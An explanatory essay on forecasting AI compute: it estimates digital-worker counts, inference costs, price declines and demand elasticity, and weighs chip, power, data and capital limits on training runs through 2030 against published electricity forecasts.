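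Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* counts tokens rather than brains. In 2025 OpenAI had an estimated 480,000 H100-equivalents for running models, enough for about 10^25 FLOP a day. At a guessed 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, GPT-5 could produce 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. Usage data gave a similar answer. ChatGPT sent around 4 billion messages a day, and at 4,000 tokens each, plus some business use, that comes to 20 trillion. Epoch AI settled on 19 trillion and converted this into workers in two ways:

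```
by thinking speed:  380 words a minute for 8 hours ≈ 240,000 tokens a day
                    19 trillion ÷ 240,000 ≈ 80 million workers

by task:            100,000 to 1 million tokens per hour of human work
                    19 trillion ÷ (0.8 to 8 million a day) ≈ 2.4 to 24 million workers
```

The second method seems better because it uses the number of tokens GPT-5 needed for METR's software tasks, while the first assumes that a token from GPT-5 is worth as much as a token of human thought. Epoch AI combined the two methods and estimated 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. Dividing the same compute by 10^15 FLOP/s per brain gives only about 100,000 workers.

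The gap arises because GPT-5 did these tasks with much less arithmetic than a brain would, if Carlsmith's central estimate is right:

```
GPT-5, one-hour task:  10^16 to 6 × 10^17 FLOP
brain, one hour:       10^15 × 3,600 s = 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP
```

This doesn't show that the brain estimate is too high for a general worker, because the figure of 7 million workers applies only to the tasks GPT-5 could do. It couldn't do many others with any number of tokens.

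The number of workers also depends on how fast each one works. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) estimates that the world's chips could run 6.8 million digital employees, but that their output of code and documents could match that of 68 million to 680 million people. Agents that click through ordinary desktop software are no faster than people and take 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps. Dean expects that by the end of 2027 a leading company will be able to use 6% of its compute to run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed, which a forecaster could count as either one million workers or fifty million.

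### Running copies on the training chips

Other estimates start from the training run, since the chips that trained a model can run it afterwards. Davidson made this calculation for GPT-4:

```
3 × 10^25 FLOP ÷ 115 days ≈ 3 × 10^18 FLOP/s
3 × 10^18 ÷ 10^12 FLOP per token = 3 million tokens per second
3 million ÷ 10 tokens per second per copy = 300,000 copies
```

With this method, larger training runs lead to more copies, even though each copy needs more computing power to run. If a developer follows the Chinchilla rule, it uses a hundred times the training compute to train a model ten times as large. Each token then takes ten times the FLOP, but the developer has a hundred times the computing power, so it can run ten times as many copies. Davidson therefore expected 3 million copies of GPT-5 and 30 million of GPT-6. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, assumed that better algorithms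 would keep the cost per token flat, and estimated perhaps 100 million human equivalents for the first AI that can do any professional's job. More cautious assumptions give tens of thousands.

The main objection is that a developer could run its AI on more chips than it used for training. Final training runs already take only a minority of its compute. If its AI could do any remote job, it could also earn more from a rented chip than almost any other customer, so it could outbid them for the world's data centers. A rival with similar AI would push up rents, but the chips would still run AI workers.

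This would take time, because cloud companies have existing contracts and employers need to decide what to buy. The training-run method is therefore reasonable for the first few months. For later years, a forecaster should start from the world's stock of chips, which is much larger than any one developer's share.

The calculation also leaves out memory and communication between chips. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) includes both when comparing chips for running models.

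### From memory chips to agents

Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, started from memory. AI chips need a fast kind called high-bandwidth memory, and its supply limits how many of them manufacturers can make. The estimate has three steps:

```
memory shipped in 2025–2027  →  number of GB300-equivalent chips
chips × agents per chip      =  agents running at once
agents × 168 ÷ 40            =  full-time workers, counted by hours
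```

The last step is included because an agent can work all 168 hours of the week. Here, an agent is one continuously running session of a model, such as the models behind coding assistants.

The result depends mostly on the model. According to Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the chips could run 30 to 60 million agents on Claude Fable 5, up to about 170 million on other frontier models, and 1.9 billion on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper Chinese model. The frontier agents would work the same number of hours as roughly 140 to 720 million full-time employees, and the DeepSeek agents the same number as 8 billion. The United States has about 100 million knowledge workers.

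These are estimates of capacity, and they assume that every chip runs agents. But developers use much of their compute for research, and Li and Bye note that construction could delay the use of the chips.

The number of agents a chip can support depends on how many tokens the chip can produce each second and how many an agent uses. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works this out for Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model with a trillion parameters. At half a byte per parameter, the model takes up 500 gigabytes, which a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips can read from memory in about 0.9 milliseconds. The rack has to repeat this reading for each new token in a response, but one reading can produce a token for each of many users. Serving more users at once therefore reduces the rack time needed per token, until the arithmetic takes longer than the reading.

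With 8,000-token prompts, the rack reaches that point at around 870 users. With 25,000-token prompts it gets there at 130, because the arithmetic grows faster than the amount of data to move. Epoch AI compared its calculations with 111 real runs of a nearly identical model and lowered the rack's output on short prompts from 640,000 tokens a second to 400,000. It then scaled up to the 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips in the world at the end of 2025. Dividing the results by 35 tokens a second, the slowest speed Epoch AI thinks users would accept, gives a rough number of agents:

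| Tokens read and written per request | Output tokens per second, worldwide | Agents at 35 tokens per second | Agents per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 and 1,000 | 20 billion | 570 million | 170 |
| 25,000 and 1,000 | 6 billion | 170 million | 50 |
| 128,000 and 1,000 | 500 million | 14 million | 4 |

Prompt length alone changes the number of agents fortyfold. Coding sessions can easily run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, so the bottom row might seem the most realistic for agents.

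But it is probably too pessimistic, because Epoch AI treated every request as new. A real agent mostly rereads text it has already processed, and the chips can keep the results in memory instead of repeating the work. For this reason, SemiAnalysis, which tests AI hardware, spent more than $3 million collecting real coding traffic, after using single requests of fixed length in its earlier tests. Keeping old results uses a lot of memory, so agents may need fewer FLOP than the table suggests but more memory chips.

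### What an AI worker costs

Epoch AI estimated that when GPT-5 could do a task that takes a software engineer an hour, it did so for $1 to $10, while the engineer would cost $50 to $100. In 2022, Barak had guessed that a model that could replace a remote worker would cost $100 to $1,000 an hour. GPT-5 cost far less than that, but it could do only some of a remote worker's tasks.

The best agents of 2026 cost much more to keep running. Li and Bye calculate that if a fifth of the projected chips served paying customers at current prices, they would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. The upper figure is about twice the lower one, as it is for the 30 to 60 million agents on Claude Fable 5, so the revenue figures probably refer to those agents:

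```
$2.6 trillion ÷ (20% × 30 million agents) ≈ $430,000 per agent per year
$430,000 ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ $50 an hour
```

If this is right, an hour of a top agent's time costs about as much as an hour of an engineer's. The agent can still be a much better deal if it does a day's work in that hour.

Some employers already use AI on this scale. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. That would pay for two of the $50-an-hour agents running around the clock, and is three to six times what an engineer earns in a day at $50 to $100 an hour. But OpenAI doesn't pay list prices for its own models. Epoch AI guesses that about half of OpenAI's list prices is gross profit, so the real cost may be closer to $1,200.

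The amount of AI that OpenAI's researchers use is a poor guide to how much other people will buy. If all 30 million of the world's software engineers used $2,400 worth of AI on each of 250 working days, they would spend $18 trillion a year. Li and Bye expect the leading developers' combined revenue to reach about $1 trillion by the end of 2027 if it keeps growing fivefold a year. Most engineers could use AI the way OpenAI's researchers do only if it became much cheaper.

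### Tokens wanted and tokens available

To see whether demand was catching up with capacity, Epoch AI compared its supply figures with several measures of use:

- Google processed 1.2 billion tokens a second across its products. If users send eight tokens for each one they get back, about 130 million of these were output tokens.
- All providers together processed around 5 billion a second, according to the newsletter Exponential View. At the same ratio, that is about 560 million output tokens.
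- Software engineers could want 200 million to 4 billion output tokens a second, if everyone who uses AI daily used as much as employees of Meta or Apple.

The last figure is based on 30 million engineers and a 2025 survey in which 47% of engineers used AI every day. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, which implies roughly a million output tokens per employee per day. Apple reportedly allows some engineers $300 of tokens a day, which would buy 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. This is a spending limit, and few engineers elsewhere have such a budget, so the upper end is a better measure of potential demand than of what people would buy now.

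Actual use in these figures is far below the 20 billion tokens a second that the chips could produce from short prompts, but about equal to the 500 million they could produce from the longest ones. Whether there was a shortage therefore depends on how much of the traffic came from agents with long prompts. Epoch AI's case rests more on the growth rates. Token use was growing about 10× a year, while capacity for a fixed model was growing 3.4×. If capacity starts out five times as large as use, a shortage arrives in a year and a half:

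```
ln(5) ÷ ln(10 ÷ 3.4) ≈ 1.5 years
```

At the 4.6-fold growth that Li found in capacity to run agents, the wait would be about two years.

The tenfold growth in tokens probably overstates the growth in demand for compute. *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* (Downing, 2026) reports that agents accounted for 7.3 trillion tokens and people for 1.4 trillion on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models. Much of the agents' total was text they had already processed, which takes far less arithmetic than new text. Small models, which use less compute per token, may also have handled much of the growth. Part of the increase also came from people buying more as prices fell. Epoch AI acknowledges most of these problems but still thinks demand at a fixed price was probably outgrowing supply.

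Later events support that conclusion. Anthropic had already cut users' quotas at busy times. In November, Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) said demand still exceeded supply. Epoch AI expects a shortage to raise the price of the largest models, which would then be used mainly for valuable work such as programming. Everyone else could use smaller models, which would soon be as good as today's best models if efficiency keeps improving.

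### How fast the price is falling

Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, found that the cost of a fixed level of performance on five benchmarks has fallen about 47% per quarter since 2023, or 13× a year. The method finds the cheapest model that reaches a given score at each date (Roodman and Bye, 2026, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*). The scores come from tests of mathematics and science and from games such as chess.

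*The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) highlights the most striking example, a roughly 725-fold price drop in less than 18 months. In January 2025, o3 cost about $0.30 a question to score 75% on a set of hard science questions. GPT-5.6 Luna later scored about the same for $0.0004 a question. At the average rate, the price would have fallen only 47-fold in that time, so this example is far from typical.

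Prices for real work may also be falling more slowly than prices for a given benchmark score, because a small model tuned to well-known tests may be less useful for an unfamiliar job than an expensive model with the same score.

The falling price makes Li and Bye's revenue estimate hard to interpret. A commenter on their article objected that keeping prices at current levels was a big assumption when they halve every quarter. With prices falling 13× a year, the $2.6 trillion would shrink to $200 billion in twelve months if customers bought the same work at the same level of ability. Revenue could stay up if developers used the chips for better models that sell at higher prices, or if customers bought much more.

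### When cheaper AI needs more chips

Economists describe how strongly buyers respond to a price with its elasticity. If the elasticity is 1, a tenfold fall in price leads to a tenfold increase in use, and total spending stays the same. More generally:

```
growth in use = (fall in price)^elasticity
```

The effect on compute depends on why the price fell. If each task now needs a tenth of the FLOP, total compute rises only if use grows more than tenfold. If the chips themselves became ten times cheaper and each task needs as many FLOP as before, any growth in use raises total compute:

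| Elasticity | Use after a tenfold price fall | Total compute, if tasks need a tenth of the FLOP | Total compute, if only chips got cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2× | 0.32× | 3.2× |
| 1 | 10× | 1× | 10× |
| 1.5 | 32× | 3.2× | 32× |

The fall in AI prices is a mixture of the two. Chip performance per dollar improves about 1.49× a year. If the rest of the 13× comes from tasks needing fewer FLOP, the compute per task falls 8.7× a year, ignoring changes in profit margins. Demand for inference compute then grows as follows:

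```
elasticity 0.8:  13^0.8 ÷ 8.7 ≈ 0.9× a year
elasticity 1.0:  13^1.0 ÷ 8.7 ≈ 1.5× a year
elasticity 1.2:  13^1.2 ÷ 8.7 ≈ 2.5× a year
```

With an elasticity of 1.2, demand would grow about 2.5× a year, just enough to match the growth in the computing power of new chips according to *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You). Over five years, demand would grow nearly a hundredfold. With an elasticity of 0.8, it would fall by almost half.

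If lower prices had caused all of the developers' fivefold annual revenue growth, the elasticity would be about 1.6. This is only a rough upper limit, because models also improved. A cleaner test would be to cut the price of an unchanged model for some customers and measure how much more they use it.

For a forecast, it doesn't matter much whether new demand comes from lower prices or better models, as long as both trends continue. Compute use could rise rapidly even with a price elasticity of demand below 1, if each new generation of models can do enough new kinds of work.

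### Why demand might keep multiplying

CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, a company blog post, argues that many jobs, such as reading every scientific paper on a topic, need only a good-enough model applied thousands of times. Few people would pay $10 a paper for this, but at a cent a paper it becomes routine. CatalystNeuro says a given level of ability costs about a thirtieth of what it did a year earlier, a faster fall than Roodman's average.

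Agent use also isn't limited by how many answers a person can read in a day, as chatbot use was. An agent can use the output of other agents, and nobody has to read most of it. On OpenRouter, agents already account for about five times as many tokens as people do.

Revenue growth is some evidence that customers want more than developers can supply. *Why compute might get 10x more expensive*, a blog post, notes that Anthropic's revenue has grown 10× a year while AI companies' compute has grown 3×. If both trends continued, revenue per unit of compute would have to more than triple each year. A developer can get part of that increase by moving chips from research to serving customers or by serving its models more efficiently. After that, it has to charge more for each unit of compute, which works only if the models do more valuable work. The post supposes that the revenue trend will continue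 but acknowledges that it may well not.

### What could limit it

Growth so far has come from a narrow range of uses. *Ways to think about token pricing* attributes the shortage of early 2026 almost entirely to software development. Programming suits AI unusually well, because a computer can check much of the work and programmers like to try new tools. If other professions adopt agents more slowly, demand could level off once most programmers have as many agents as they can use. The article also suggests that models may become low-margin commodities. That would hurt AI developers' profits, but lower prices should encourage people to use more compute.

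Usefulness also limits demand. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its staff's work, according to its *Our latest work*. None met its standard for an employee, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest scorers on its capabilities index. An agent that falls short can still save a lot of time, but someone has to check its work, so the number of agents a company can use depends partly on how many people can supervise them. This limit weakens as models become more reliable.

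Money could become a constraint sooner. Even the lower of Li and Bye's figures, $2.6 trillion a year, is more than twice what developers would be earning at the end of 2027 if revenue followed the fivefold trend. Customers would have to pay for the agents out of saved wages or new income from the agents, and reorganizing a company to produce either can take years. Li and Bye accept that there could be a glut of agents.

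A glut would lower prices, and at lower prices people would use agents for tasks that aren't worth paying for now. The chips companies had already bought would probably stay fairly busy. But developers and cloud companies would earn less from them and have reason to order fewer the next year, so weak demand might show up in chip orders before it did in the number of tokens people use.

Efficiency could also reduce demand for compute even if people want much more work from AI. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference*, a forum post, points out that the number of tokens needed per unit of useful work is poorly measured. In METR's tasks, GPT-5 used 100,000 to a million tokens for work that would take a person an hour. If a billion people each wanted that much work from GPT-5 every day, they would need 1.2 to 12 billion tokens a second.

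## Checking the forecast against chips, power and money

A forecast of demand can come true only if somebody can build the hardware, power it and pay for it. To check this, a forecaster converts the FLOP into chips, and the chips into electricity and money:

```
chips = FLOP ÷ (10^15 FLOP/s × 0.40 × seconds)
power = chips × watts per H100-equivalent
cost  = chips × dollars per H100-equivalent
```

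For 2027, Dean expected each H100-equivalent to need 550 watts, including its share of the data center, and to cost $15,000 to own. With these figures, a run of 10^29 FLOP lasting 8.6 months takes 11 million H100-equivalents, 6 gigawatts (GW, or billions of watts) and about $170 billion. If the developer can devote only a fifth of its compute to the run, it needs 55 million H100-equivalents, 30 GW and $830 billion in total.

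Chipmakers had sold only about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, so this wasn't possible then. The date it becomes possible depends on how fast the chip supply grows and how much of it one developer can get.

### Where the growth came from

A training run can use more chips, faster chips or more time. Epoch AI measured all three for the largest models since 2018:

| Source of growth | Growth per year | 80% interval | Share of the total |
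|---|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69× | 1.50× to 1.91× | about 40% |
| Longer runs | 1.53× | 1.37× to 1.71× | about 33% |
| Faster chips | 1.41× | 1.36× to 1.48× | about 27% |

Multiplied together, the three rates give growth of 3.6× a year. This is somewhat less than the 4.2× growth in training compute over the same period, because some models lack data on some of the factors. Better utilization may have added another 1.1× a year, but only 22 models had figures for it.

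Longer runs are the cheapest of the three, since the developer doesn't have to buy anything new. But they stop being worthwhile at some point. A developer who wants a finished model by a certain date can start early, or wait for better chips and algorithms and train for less time. If chips and algorithms together improve by a factor of g each year, a run of L years has to start with methods that are g^L times worse than those available at the end:

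```
useful computation ∝ L ÷ g^L
best length in years = 1 ÷ ln(g)

algorithms 3× and chips 1.35× a year: g = 4.05, best length ≈ 8.6 months
algorithms 6× and chips 1.35× a year: g = 8.1,  best length ≈ 5.7 months
```

The first result matches Epoch AI's estimate, which has an interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. Frontier runs have lengthened by about 1.4× a year since 2020. If that trend continues, they would reach the limit around May 2027, though they could reach it as early as August 2025 or as late as September 2029.

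A training run can go somewhat past this limit without losing much. By the same formula, a one-year run does 94% as much useful computation as a run of the best length, though a two-year run does only 46%. Developers can also add newly bought chips partway through. But if algorithms now improve sixfold a year or faster, as the recent estimates suggest, some developers may already be training for too long.

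Once training runs stop getting longer, the number of chips has to grow 2.6× a year instead of 1.69× to keep training compute growing at the same rate.

### Training compute against chip sales

Training compute for frontier language models has grown 5× a year, with an interval of 4× to 6× according to Epoch AI. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown only 2.5× a year since 2024, as You found. The largest run therefore needs twice as large a share of new supply each year. If it starts at 1%, it takes everything in less than seven years:

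```
training grows 4× a year: ln(100) ÷ ln(4 ÷ 2.5) ≈ 9.8 years
training grows 5× a year: ln(100) ÷ ln(5 ÷ 2.5) ≈ 6.6 years
training grows 6× a year: ln(100) ÷ ln(6 ÷ 2.5) ≈ 5.3 years
```

A starting share of 1% is about right. The roughly 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025 could have done 5.5 × 10^28 FLOP in a hundred days at 40% utilization, and Grok 4's estimated training compute is 0.9% of that.

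The comparison looks better against the total stock of AI chips, which Epoch AI estimates has grown 3.3× a year since 2022. A run using 1% of the stock would then take 11 years to need all of it. But the stock grew faster than 2.5× a year partly because of a surge in 2023, when quarterly additions grew roughly 6× a year, according to Epoch AI. If sales keep growing 2.5× a year, the stock's growth will slow toward that rate. The stock tripled in 2025 to about 20 million H100-equivalents, and with that sales growth it would reach 53 million at the end of 2026 and 137 million at the end of 2027.

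Supply grows unevenly, though. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* reports that Broadcom, which makes Google's AI chips, shipped twice as much computing power in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second. Most of the increase came from shipping about 65% more chips, and the rest came from a switch to faster ones. A forecaster who extrapolated from that quarter alone would have predicted growth of 16× a year.

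### Taking a larger share

AI developers' compute can grow faster than chip production for a while if they take a larger share from other users. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and the five developers with the most compute probably used less than half. The rest went to smaller developers, cloud customers and other uses, such as choosing what people see on Instagram.

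Epoch AI gives an example in which the top two developers start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple theirs every year while the world's total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five.

There are already signs of this. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data center in Memphis, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. The hourly price of renting AI chips rose about 30% that year, and Epoch AI thinks OpenAI and Anthropic are the most likely cause. Most developers don't need to own the chips they use. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and they rent much of it out.

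A developer also has room to make its final runs larger without buying anything. Suppose OpenAI had used a fifth of its compute at the end of 2025 for 8.6 months:

```
1.74 million × 0.20 × 10^15 FLOP/s × 0.40 × 2.26 × 10^7 s ≈ 3.1 × 10^27 FLOP
```

That is six times the estimate for Grok 4. If OpenAI also raised its share of world compute fourfold, to about half, the run could be 25 times as large as Grok 4's even without growth in the world's supply. Since training needs to outgrow supply by 2× a year, this 25-fold increase would last about 4.6 years, until the middle of 2030. Only one developer could do this, because two companies with half the world's compute each would leave nothing for anyone else. Serving customers could also use up the spare capacity before training does.

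### Why inference capacity grew faster

Raw computing capacity seems to understate how fast the supply of chips for running models is growing. Li found that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6× in a year, while raw 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6×.

Part of the reason is that memory speed, rather than arithmetic speed, often limits how quickly a model can generate text. Epoch AI estimates that the combined memory speed of the world's AI chips grows 4.1× a year and their arithmetic speed 3.4×. But faster memory can't explain the whole gap, because when Epoch AI simulated a fixed model on these chips, capacity grew at about 3.4× a year for both short and long prompts.

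Li's measure also takes account of communication between chips, which matters because newer chips come in large racks that work almost like a single machine. A rough comparison shows why this helps agents. Kimi K2.6 takes up 500 gigabytes, and the stored results for a 128,000-token session take up about 4.5 gigabytes:

| | Server with 8 H100s | Rack with 72 GB200s |
|---|---|---|
| Total memory | 640 GB | 13,400 GB |
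| Left after loading the model | 140 GB | 12,900 GB |
| Long sessions that fit | 31 | about 2,900 |
| Long sessions per chip | 4 | 40 |

Each GB200 can hold ten times as many long sessions, but it does 8-bit arithmetic only about 2.5 times as fast. The gain in actual output is smaller because other factors become the limit and most of the world's chips are older.

Some of this gain came from the switch to rack-sized systems, and Li expects growth to slow. For the next year or two, a forecaster could reasonably use 2.5× for pretraining and closer to 4× for serving agents. Reinforcement learning falls in between because the model spends much of it writing attempts at tasks. Comparing all training compute with raw chip sales may therefore somewhat overstate how tight chip supply is.

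### The limits to 2030

In 2024, Epoch AI examined whether training compute could keep growing 4× a year until 2030. It considered four possible limits and estimated the largest run each would allow:

| Limit | Supply by 2030 | Largest run, FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 GW | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across several US sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips for one run | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
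| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Epoch AI concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be possible by 2030. That would exceed GPT-4's training compute by about the same factor as GPT-4's exceeded GPT-2's. Epoch AI expected power to become the first constraint and chips the second.

**Power.** The calculation started from Llama 3.1 405B, whose 16,000 chips needed 27 megawatts:

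```
27 MW × 5,000 (larger run) ÷ 24 ≈ 6 GW

24 = 4 (more efficient chips) × 2 (8-bit arithmetic) × 3 (longer run)
```

Epoch AI expected US data center capacity to grow from 40 GW to 90 GW, with 30 GW of that for AI. If the largest company had a third of the AI capacity and put 80% of it into one run, the run would have about 8 GW, which is just enough.

That estimate of supply, in which AI capacity grows 47% a year from 3 GW at the end of 2023, now looks much too low. By the end of 2025, the AI chips sold worldwide would draw more than 10 GW, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. A data center typically draws about twice as much power as its chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, which brings the total to 20 GW. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts the US share of AI compute since 2022 at 72%. The US had therefore probably received chips needing about 15 GW,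 half the amount expected for 2030, although some were not yet installed.

The largest single sites now have about 1 GW of power capacity, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the capacity of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that rate, a site would pass 5 GW in the second half of 2028 and 20 GW in 2030. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) had extrapolated that the leading system of 2030 would need 9 GW, use two million chips and cost $200 billion.

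**Chips.** The 2024 analysis predicted that chip production would be limited by the supply of high-bandwidth memory and by advanced packaging, which joins the memory to the processor. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* confirms that these were the bottlenecks in 2025, although production still grew fast. The central estimate in 2024 was that a developer could use 100 million H100-equivalents for one training run by 2030. If sales kept growing 2.5× a year, the world would have almost 900 million by the end of 2029, and one developer would need about a ninth of them for such a run.

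**Data.** A training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP needs about 800 trillion tokens at 20 tokens per parameter. Patel and Han say current training sets already hold hundreds of trillions. Data may therefore limit pretraining before power does. Reinforcement learning partly avoids this limit because it needs tasks and ways to check the answers rather than more text.

**Latency.** Training consists of many updates, each of which must finish before the next can start. Within an update, the data must pass through the model's layers in order. Developers can process more text in each update, but beyond a certain amount the extra text helps less and less. Even the low end of the latency limit is 6,000 times the estimate for Grok 4, so nobody has tested it.

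Shorter runs lower this limit, because a run half as long has time for only half as many updates. Long reasoning could lower it further. A model generating 35 tokens a second takes 48 minutes to finish a 100,000-token attempt. If every update had to wait for such an attempt, an 8.6-month run would have time for fewer than 8,000 updates. Developers can avoid much of this waiting by overlapping the attempts.

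To reach a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2030, training compute needs to grow only about 3× a year from Grok 4. The hardware will probably allow a run that large, but Anthropic's much smaller runs suggest that developers may not want one.

### Two projections of the largest runs

The AI 2027 forecast, published in April 2025, multiplied three growth rates:

```
1.35× (better chips) × 1.65× (more chips) × 1.5× (leading company's share) ≈ 3.4× a year
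```

Dean expected memory and packaging plants to double their capacity every year, but he thought some of the gain would be lost because newer chips are harder to make. He projected that by the end of 2027 there would be 100 million H100-equivalents, with 15% to 20% of them at the leading company, and that AI data centers would draw about 60 GW worldwide. He thought a shortage of the silicon wafers that chips are made from would slow growth in chip production to about 1.25× a year after 2027.

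So far the forecast has been slightly too low. Dean projected a stock of 18 million at the end of 2025, but Epoch AI later estimated that about 20 million had been sold. He expected spending on AI data centers to reach $1 trillion in 2027, and it was approaching that rate in 2026. If sales keep growing 2.5× a year, the stock will pass 100 million a few months earlier than he projected.

Nesov's projection goes further, to 2031, and he starts from the memory needed to run a model. He asks how large a model can be while still writing 80 tokens a second. With a common trick that produces about three tokens per pass, each pass can take 37.5 milliseconds. A GB200 needs 24 milliseconds to read its whole memory, so only a few racks can work one after another. With two racks, half of whose memory holds the model at half a byte per parameter, the limit is:

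```
2 × 13.8 terabytes × 0.5 ÷ 0.5 bytes ≈ 27.6 trillion parameters
```

A developer may not have enough training compute for a model this large, so Nesov also projects the compute:

| Year | Total parameters | Pretraining FLOP | Growth per year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10 trillion | 1.3 × 10^27 | |
| 2028 | 240 trillion | 2 × 10^28 | 3.9× |
| 2031 | 1.4 quadrillion | 2.2 × 10^29 | 2.2× |

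He expects developers to need 4.5 times as much unique text as they will have in 2028, and 15 times as much in 2031. They would have to repeat text and build larger models to make up for the shortage, so each additional FLOP would help less.

The two forecasts agree fairly well where they overlap. In Dean's forecast, the leading company puts a fifth of its compute into training runs at the end of 2027, which comes to about 1.2 × 10^28 FLOP over a hundred days. Both forecasts have the leading developers at around 10 GW by then, and OpenAI's own forecast is in the low double digits of gigawatts. The two are not fully independent, since both draw on the same small pool of industry estimates.

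Dean and Nesov differ more about what happens next. In Dean's scenario, AI has taken over much of the research by then, and 35% of the leading company's compute goes to experiments. Nesov assumes that current methods continue, but warns that a new algorithm could upset the projection at any time.

His figures also predate Anthropic's disclosure. He has since divided his estimate for a 2027 model by four. The same cut would put the 2031 run at about 5 × 10^28 FLOP, on roughly the same hardware.

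### Electricity forecasts

An electricity forecast is a compute forecast in another unit. A gigawatt running all year uses 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billions of kilowatt-hours):

```
TWh per year = GW of capacity × share in use × 8.76
growth in power = growth in compute ÷ growth in chip efficiency
```

The energy efficiency of AI chips improved about 1.28× a year between 2010 and 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, if computing power grows 2.5× a year, electricity use grows about 1.95× a year. Starting from 20 GW at the end of 2025, it would reach around 560 GW at the end of 2030, or 4,900 TWh a year if the chips run constantly. That would be roughly a sixth of the world's electricity.

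No official forecast comes close to this. The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) projected that the world's data centers would use about 945 TWh in 2030, up from 415 TWh in 2024. For the United States alone, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated in 2024 that data centers would use 325 to 580 TWh in 2028. Epoch AI checked its own estimate against Goldman Sachs's projection of 400 TWh for 2030. *Green AI Carbon Optimizer* (Chen, Gao and Zou, 2026) gives a range of 7 to 1,436 TWh for AI worldwide.

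| Forecast | What it covers | Year | TWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dean | AI, worldwide | End of 2027 | up to 540 |
| Lawrence Berkeley | All US data centers | 2028 | 325 to 580 |
| Goldman Sachs | All US data centers | 2030 | 400 |
| International Energy Agency | All data centers, worldwide | 2030 | 945 |
| Chen and colleagues | AI, worldwide | 2030 | 7 to 1,436 |
| Chip sales growing 2.5× a year | AI, worldwide | End of 2030 | up to 4,900 |

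The forecasts differ partly because they cover different things and partly because they assume data centers use different shares of their capacity. A large Virginia utility says its data centers use 60% of their capacity on average, while experts who spoke to Epoch AI put the usual figure at 40% to 50%. For these two reasons, forecasters who agree on the number of chips can still differ by a factor of two on electricity use.

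The forecasts differ most in how many chips they expect. The International Energy Agency projects that data centers' annual electricity use will rise by 530 TWh between 2024 and 2030, equivalent to about 60 GW running constantly. Even if AI gets all of that increase, AI data centers would draw only around 70 GW in 2030. Starting from 20 GW at the end of 2025, power would grow about 1.3× a year and compute about 1.7×. Using the agency's figure for electricity is therefore inconsistent with using the 2.5× trend for chips. The agency's scenarios for 2035 range from 700 to 1,700 TWh, depending mainly on how widely people adopt AI, how efficient it becomes, and whether local power shortages delay construction.

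Chen and colleagues' range is 200-fold, and nearly all of it comes from three assumptions. In the highest scenario, models double in size every year, chips use 10% less energy each year, and developers train 20 frontier models annually. In the lowest, models grow 20% a year, chips use 35% less energy, and developers train five:

```
9.4 (larger models) × 5.1 (less efficient chips) × 4 (more runs) ≈ 190
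```

The forecast then multiplies the training energy by 51 to include inference, by 1.3 for cooling and other overheads, and by 10 for energy use elsewhere, so each kilowatt-hour of training becomes 663. The factor of 51 assumes that inference uses 50 times as much energy as training. That seems high for a company like OpenAI, whose inference cost only about four times as much as its final training runs in 2024. The factor of 10 is even harder to justify. Changing just these two assumptions moves the second-highest scenario from 28 to 530 TWh.

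The low end of the forecast is already too low. At half power, data centers for the chips sold by the end of 2025 would use about 88 TWh a year, several times the 2030 figures in the two lowest scenarios. The method starts from the number of parameters, so it also leaves out growth in training text and reinforcement learning.

### What the money allows

Epoch AI found that the performance per dollar of AI chips has improved by about 49% a year since 2023, with an interval of 36% to 66%. At that rate, spending on chips has to grow about 1.7× a year for new computing power to grow 2.5× a year. This is consistent with capital spending by the large cloud companies, which has been growing by about 70% a year.

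Total AI capital spending was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, or about 3% of US GDP. Continuing any of the compute trends to 2030 soon makes this figure enormous:

| Growth in new compute per year | Required growth in spending | Spending in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | none | $1 trillion |
| 2.5× | 1.7× a year | $8 trillion |
| 4× | 2.7× a year | $52 trillion |
| 5× | 3.4× a year | $127 trillion |

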